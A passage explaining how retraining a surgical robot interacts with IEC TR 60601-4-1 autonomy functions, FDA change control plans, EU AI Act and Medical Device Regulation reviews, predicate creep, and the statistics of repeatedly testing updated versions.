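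Retraining can also change which of the four functions in IEC TR 60601-4-1 the robot performs. If the retrained robot only follows the surgeon's chosen route more smoothly, the division of work is the same, but if it now selects the route as well, it has taken over a decision from the surgeon. That would probably go beyond its original intended use, which no change control plan can allow.

The retrained robot would probably also need a new review in the EU, under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Under the AI Act, a change can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body that has certified a high-risk device's design must approve changes that could affect the device's safety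 or performance.

Even when every update passes its test, a robot can become much worse over many updates if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. The FDA's guidance therefore has makers compare each change with the device as it was before any changes. Similarly, a company that wants to show its robot is equivalent to one with a change control plan has to compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared. This should slow predicate creep, the build-up of differences across successive clearances.

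Repeated testing also gives a bad version more chances to get through. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. If a company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. So a company that plans frequent updates needs a stricter test for each one, and has to keep counting failures after every release.
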